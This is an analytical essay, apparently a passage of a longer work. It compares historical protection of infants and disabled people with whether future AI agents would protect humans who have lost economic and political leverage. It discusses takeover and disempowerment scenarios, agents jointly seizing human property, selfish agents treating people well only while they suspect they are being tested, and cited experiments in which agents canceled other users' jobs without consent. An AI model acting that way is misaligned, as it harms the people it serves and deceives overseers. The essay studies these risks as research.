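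Aristotle proposed a law against rearing deformed children. Rome's earliest law code reportedly required fathers to kill a badly deformed infant quickly, and the physician Soranus later wrote instructions for recognizing which newborns were worth raising. Plutarch described Spartan elders inspecting babies and having the weak ones thrown into a chasm. The archaeologist Debby Sneed argued in 2021 that Greek parents did not routinely kill disabled infants, citing Greek medical writers who explained how to treat babies with clubfoot. She is probably right that historians relied too heavily on Plutarch, who wrote centuries after the period he described, and on Aristotle, who may have been objecting to common practice when he proposed his law.

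Parents also exposed infants, leaving them outdoors or in a public place. Many were healthy infants whose parents were poor or did not want a girl. Strangers took some of them in, but often to raise them as slaves, so a rescue is not always evidence of concern for the child.

Killing a disabled newborn is consistent with Hamilton's rule and with Clarke's point that mothers give care conditionally, but a society that did this did not necessarily abandon older disabled people. Greeks and Romans held a ceremony some days after birth to accept a baby into the family, and parents who decided against raising a child usually did so before then. A group could therefore support an injured hunter for years and still refuse to raise a baby who was equally disabled.

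Selective infanticide is also evidence for the part of the leverage account that concerns future power. All newborns are equally powerless, so present leverage cannot explain why parents kept some and killed others. Future power can explain it, because a healthy baby would one day work, fight and support its parents. Compassion may also have played a part, if parents expected a disabled child to suffer and had no way to prevent it. But neither kin selection nor reciprocity explains why Congress gave priority to the most severely disabled children in 1975, at strangers' expense.

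## Whether the lessons carry over to societies of AI agents

Everyone who protected dependents in the cases so far was human, and nearly all of them lived in societies that could not run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Advanced AI could change both facts. If AI agents come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, parents, voters and unions could lose the leverage they used to protect dependents.

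### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have reliably served people only because they needed people to function. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments educate citizens partly for the taxes those citizens will later pay. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to attack their own neighbors. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the security forces, people would lose this influence.

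This can happen without anyone plotting against humanity, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so might fall behind other governments. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but steadily lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

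Luke Drago makes a parallel argument about what he calls the "intelligence curse". Governments that depend on oil revenue gain little by educating their citizens, and many educate them badly. Drago expects governments and companies that depend on AI revenue to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason.

Oil states vary a lot, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar amounts from natural resources, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. So rulers who don't need their people's work sometimes look after them anyway. But Eibl and Hertog think such rulers decide how much to share by judging the threats to their own power,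 and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he came to the throne. Their explanation therefore also depends on leverage, which people could lose if automated security forces removed such threats.

The claim that institutions have reliably served people *only* because the institutions need them is the strong leverage account applied to humanity as a whole. It is false as a general rule, because the United States and other rich countries support many people who have nothing to trade. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that societies often treat such people badly, as New York treated the residents of Willowbrook, and that conditions usually improved when somebody with votes, lawyers or a television camera took up their cause.

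That answer is fair, but a bigger weakness in the comparison is that the powerless were a minority in all of these societies, and the majority that supported them was human and still had leverage. Whether AI agents would support powerless humans depends on which of the causes of protection would also work on them.

### Which causes AI agents would share

AI agents have no children or other kin, and no evolutionary history of raising young. People probably came to care about strangers' children because they cared about their own, so an AI agent's concern for humans would need another origin, presumably training.

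AI agents could be excellent proxies. Timothy W.'s lawyer said parents find it very hard to enforce their children's rights in court, and a cheap, tireless AI lawyer would help many of them. But a proxy needs a reason to act for someone else. Timothy's mother acted for him because she loved him, while an AI agent would act for a particular person because somebody had trained or instructed it to. That would protect people only as long as the training or instructions kept working and other agents respected the proxy's requests.

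Humans would have little future power to offer. A selfish agent might still treat people well if it suspected that they could regain control or were testing it. This would give people some leverage, but only until the agent was sure that neither was true.

The insurance motive is weak in its usual form because an AI agent cannot become human. Ignorance would not help either. Eriksson points out that selfish people could exclude anyone they can identify as permanently dependent. This applies fully to AI agents, which could presumably tell humans from other AI agents with almost no effort.

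Some AI agents and their owners would gain when others support humans. If governments paid people a basic income, the companies that fed and housed them would lobby to keep it, much as therapists benefit from special education. But this motive favors continued spending more than it favors good treatment. It could also work against humans, since anyone who wanted the land people live on would gain from removing them.

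Reputation is harder to assess. AI agents that had to choose partners might, like people, treat kindness to the weak as a test of character, but only if some agents were kind for reasons other than reputation. Agents that could inspect one another's code or training records might not need the test. That would be good for humans only if the agents wanted partners who were kind to humans.

Laws that people make before they lose leverage could last for some time. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. The mutual aid game also shows that selfish agents can maintain an inclusive rule they would not have chosen. But laws for people without leverage have usually needed someone to press for enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems may come to draft, interpret and apply laws that people can no longer understand.

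### Old age as a closer comparison

Children are a misleading model for humans in a society of AI agents because children gain power as they grow up, while humans would be losing it. Retired people are a closer model. They once did the work, they own property, and younger people could in principle outvote or overpower them.

The economist Robin Hanson has used this comparison for years. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016), he expected robots to become better than people at almost every task, though this might take centuries, and almost all pay for work to then go to robots or their owners. His post *Retiring Humans* describes a talk to about seventy retired people, who readily understood the idea of a whole species retiring. Many believed that only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking their property. Hanson thinks they overlooked economic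 reasons for respecting property.

He also expects humans to be much richer than the machines. As the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes his view in *What the Future Holds*, plentiful machines would drive wages for both humans and machines down to the bare cost of keeping a worker going, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. A person could live well on the income from these assets without doing anything useful.

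Guive Assadi gives a reason why AI agents might leave this property alone. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI agents who own property themselves will have a stake in the legal system. Seizing what humans own might be easy, but every agent would have to worry that it could be next. A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose equally wealthy agents are thinking of dividing up everything that humans own. Let *h* be the human share of all property, and *p* the chance that an agent later loses everything because seizures have become normal. Taking part multiplies the agent's wealth by 1/(1 − *h*), and it keeps that wealth with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that wants only as much expected wealth as possible will therefore join in if

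$$\frac{1-p}{1-h} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < h$$

If humans own 10 percent of everything, a 10 percent risk of later losing out is enough to deter AI agents from stealing it, and the risk needed falls to 1 percent if humans own only 1 percent. On this argument, people become safer from theft as their share of the economy shrinks, because there is less to steal. This counts against the most pessimistic forecasts.

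But *p* may be close to zero. Agents could agree to seize only human property, and the line between humans and agents would be easy to see. For centuries, American and English law protected the property of free men while treating enslaved people as property and giving husbands control of most of what their wives owned. Excluding these groups didn't make other owners' property insecure. AI agents could also ruin people without breaking any rule about theft, for example by voting for a land tax that only highly productive owners could afford.

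Retired people are also weak evidence that property is enough, because they have almost every other source of protection. They vote, their children care about them, and the workers who support them expect to retire. Gauthier noted that the old have already paid for their care.

The expectation of retiring might have a counterpart among AI agents. Companies replace their models often, so an agent that wanted to go on existing would have reason to support a rule that newcomers respect the property of older and less capable minds. Humans would be the first to benefit. But this works only for agents that care about their own future, since other agents would lose nothing by breaking the rule. Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that it does not make sense to give property to present models, and that the right candidates for it would have desires that persist from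 one context to another.

Even if Hanson and Assadi are right, they have explained only how property owners would be safe. Most people in the world own little apart from their ability to work, and Timothy owned nothing that would have paid for his schooling. Without redistribution, a society that perfectly respected property could let such people starve, so they would still depend on someone having a reason to support them.

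### AI mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, thinks people should try to build that reason into the machines. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he dismissed plans to keep smarter systems submissive and proposed giving them "maternal instincts", Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted he didn't know how to create these instincts technically.

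Hinton kept repeating and extending the idea. In Toronto in spring 2026, he said that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He wants mothers rather than assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him. In September, after briefing US senators, he said that present systems lack this kind of concern and that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). Besides maternal instincts, he wants governments to have independent evaluators test models, and in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

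Hinton may have become less confident that the caring instinct would last. In an interview that Zhao (2025) published in December, he argued that a caring AI would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their love for their children. By October 2026 he was asking whether such a drive could last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

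The earlier argument is sound but limited. An agent that wants people to be well has a reason to keep wanting it, because people would be worse off if it stopped. But the agent could lose its care by making a mistake when rewriting itself, or through many small changes that each seemed harmless. A company could also remove that care. And Hinton said only that *most* AI mothers would want to keep the instinct.

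Several critics reject the comparison itself. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, called it the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human mothers' care depends on hormones and brain mechanisms that computers lack. As TechCentral.ie reports his view, machines can at best simulate caring, and the simulation may fail when incentives change. Thagard is right that nobody can assume caring behavior will arise on its own. But his objection does not show that only hormones can produce it, and someone who needs food mostly needs the behavior to be reliable.

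In the LessWrong post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two says her own instinct sometimes gives way to exhaustion. She thinks maternal instinct is more like a phase than a permanent supply of love, and that some mothers disguise domination as care. A commenter replied that AI developers could leave out the exhaustion and the competing interests. That would address the exhaustion but not the domination, since a mother who never tired could still be controlling.

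The history of infanticide raises another problem because maternal care has often depended partly on what the mother expects of the child. Ordinary mothers also raise children who will grow up, whereas humans would never catch up with a superintelligent parent. Hinton therefore needs a mother like Timothy's.

### Whether training could replace evolved care

Evolution gave people a starting point for caring about others. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a "steering subsystem" in the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, as a fairly fixed set of evolved rules, while the cortex can learn almost anything. Children still need to learn how to treat other people, but they begin with a brain that already responds to faces, voices and pain. Developers of AI agents would have to supply a substitute for these responses.

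*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes weaving values into a model's first training data, as parents do in bringing up a child, instead of correcting a finished model, in the hope that the model could not function without those values. This is an untested suggestion for research. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reports that suitably sized artificial networks can come to represent themselves and others in overlapping ways, somewhat like the brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. These patterns supported cooperation, but that is limited evidence here because humans without leverage would need help from agents that gained nothing by cooperating with them.

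In November 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had begun work on his proposal, and he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes this reply and attempts a very small version of the proposal. In a simulated world, a few people sometimes ask for water. A "child" network can earn 3 points by bringing it or a different reward by working on its own task. A "mother" network teaches the child to grade each action by what happens to the thirsty person. Causing no harm scores 1, letting the request lapse scores 0.2 and giving poisoned water scores 0. Then the mother network is removed and the reward for the child's own task goes up.

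Balogh proves that a network will not learn by itself to care about another person if neither its goal nor its information depends on what happens to that person. Relabeling harm as help would not change what it learned, so somebody has to add the concern from outside.

How they put it in also matters. In a simplified case, the child can bring water for 3 points or do the other task for *r* points while the request lapses. If the child multiplies each reward by its grade, it compares 3 with 0.2*r* and abandons the thirsty person once *r* is above 15. If it loses a fixed 10 points for neglect, it abandons them once *r* is above 13. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes every action graded below one half, whatever its reward, whenever a better one is available.

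With the veto and a rule blocking any update that would damage the grading, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. This cleanly demonstrates that learned care can survive a growing temptation. But the main guarantees cover a world with only 27 kinds of situation, and the network receives a correct, ready-made description of each. The protection also came from outside the child, and Balogh has no general result on Hinton's question of whether the child would choose to keep it.

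### Whether competition would preserve care

Suppose that developers succeed, and most AI agents care about people. Caring has a price, because an agent that spends resources on humans has less to invest in growing. Say that caring agents give up 1 percent of their resources in each round of investment and indifferent agents give up nothing. If caring agents start with a share *s* of all resources, the ratio of their resources to everyone else's after *n* rounds is

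$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,(0.99)^n$$

If the agents that care started with 90 percent, they would hold 77 percent after 100 rounds, 31 percent after 300 and about 6 percent after 500. The example is invented, and real agents might gain customers or trust by caring. It shows only that a small, steady disadvantage can have a large effect over a long time, even if no agent changes its mind.

Parental love survived a similar pressure because it helped parents leave descendants. AI agents that cared for humans would have no such advantage unless people or other agents created one.

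The obvious arrangement is a law requiring every agent to pay the same 1 percent, so that indifferent agents would gain nothing by their indifference. Large British manufacturers supported factory inspection in 1833 partly for this reason. Caring agents could pass such a law most easily while they still held most of the resources. The law would have to cover every country, because a country that exempted its agents could grow faster than the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to be one of the strongest pressures against human interests.

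AI agents are also more alike than people are. Even in societies that treated dependents terribly, somebody usually objected, such as Bishop Galen or the doctors and reporters who exposed Willowbrook. If most agents ran on a few models, a flaw in one model could affect millions of agents at once and leave fewer dissenters. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives a small example. Fifty agents built on OpenAI's GPT chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, while the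 people's averaged 44 because they behaved differently, though nobody had meant to favor them.

### Experiments with agents that act for people

In a study published in 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared how versions of ChatGPT and tens of thousands of people played the dictator game, and found the models more generous than the typical person. Those models are now obsolete, but the method would be flawed for newer ones too. A model has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away, and it has read many descriptions of the game and of what decent people do in it. People gave much less when they had earned the money they were dividing. A similar test for AI agents would have to make generosity interfere with a goal they were pursuing.

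In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate prices for buyers and sellers, and the outcome depended heavily on which model each side used. An agent told to get a good price has no instruction to go easy on a weaker opponent. People who could afford only a weak agent would then get worse deals, even with an agent representing them.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when everyone has an agent of similar ability. They simulated users who had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served all the users. In others each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows how two of Anthropic's models did.

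| Shared resource and measure of success | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
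| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Having a personal proxy left the group worse off every time. In the fourth setting, users ordered food or booked trips together, and one made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent acting for everyone honored the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. At least one agent overrode it in roughly two thirds to three quarters of team runs, depending on the model.

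Most of this looks more like inattention than callousness. Users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs it hadn't read the message when it paid. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read everything, Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent without the check. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, which was higher than the single agent's. Checks and instructions like these can do a lot for people whose agents are already disposed to help them.

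In the computing budget runs, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The groups usually scored higher in runs where this happened, so an overseer who looked only at the total score would reward agents for overriding one another's users.

None of the users in *Worse Together* was weaker than the others, so the paper tests coordination rather than the treatment of dependents. A closer test would give one user no agent, no vote and nothing to trade, then increase what the other agents could gain by ignoring that user.

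### Being cared for and having a say

People could be healthy, rich and safe among AI agents and still have no say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a disaster even if nobody's standard of living falls, and compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison is a little unfair to a society that cared about its people, since farmers raise cattle for slaughter. But relatives and guardians have ignored what disabled people wanted even when they sincerely cared about them.

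Hinton accepts the loss of control more readily than most of his critics do. He compares people to babies and AI to their parent, but even babies need more from a parent than safety. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik to argue that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to run their own life, while a bad one makes them passive by giving them whatever they ask for. The danger is that people who never have to choose, promise or take a risk will gradually stop caring about anything.

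On this view, a caring AI would let people make real decisions, including some they would get wrong. Yet Rousse also endorses the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often act against someone's immediate wishes for their deeper good. Guardians have used the same reasoning to overrule adults who knew where they wanted to live. Whoever decides what counts as a person's deeper good has power over that person, and people without leverage would have no way to correct a caregiver who was kind but mistaken.

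A vote would help humans only if AI agents respected the result. If humans kept their parliaments while AI systems ran the police, the courts and the economy, the agents would need a reason to carry out what voters decided. They might do so because their training made them care about what people choose, or because they still used an old constitution to coordinate their behavior. Political rights would therefore depend on the same uncertain conditions as a right to food.

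People have bargaining power for now. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a group whose power is about to fade should demand a lasting right rather than a payment, because payments stop once the group is no longer a threat. People who expect AI to replace their labor are in a similar position. A government's promise to share the profits would be worth less to them than ownership, votes and control over how companies train AI. But the model assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back, and people could not rely on that if AI agents enforced the law.
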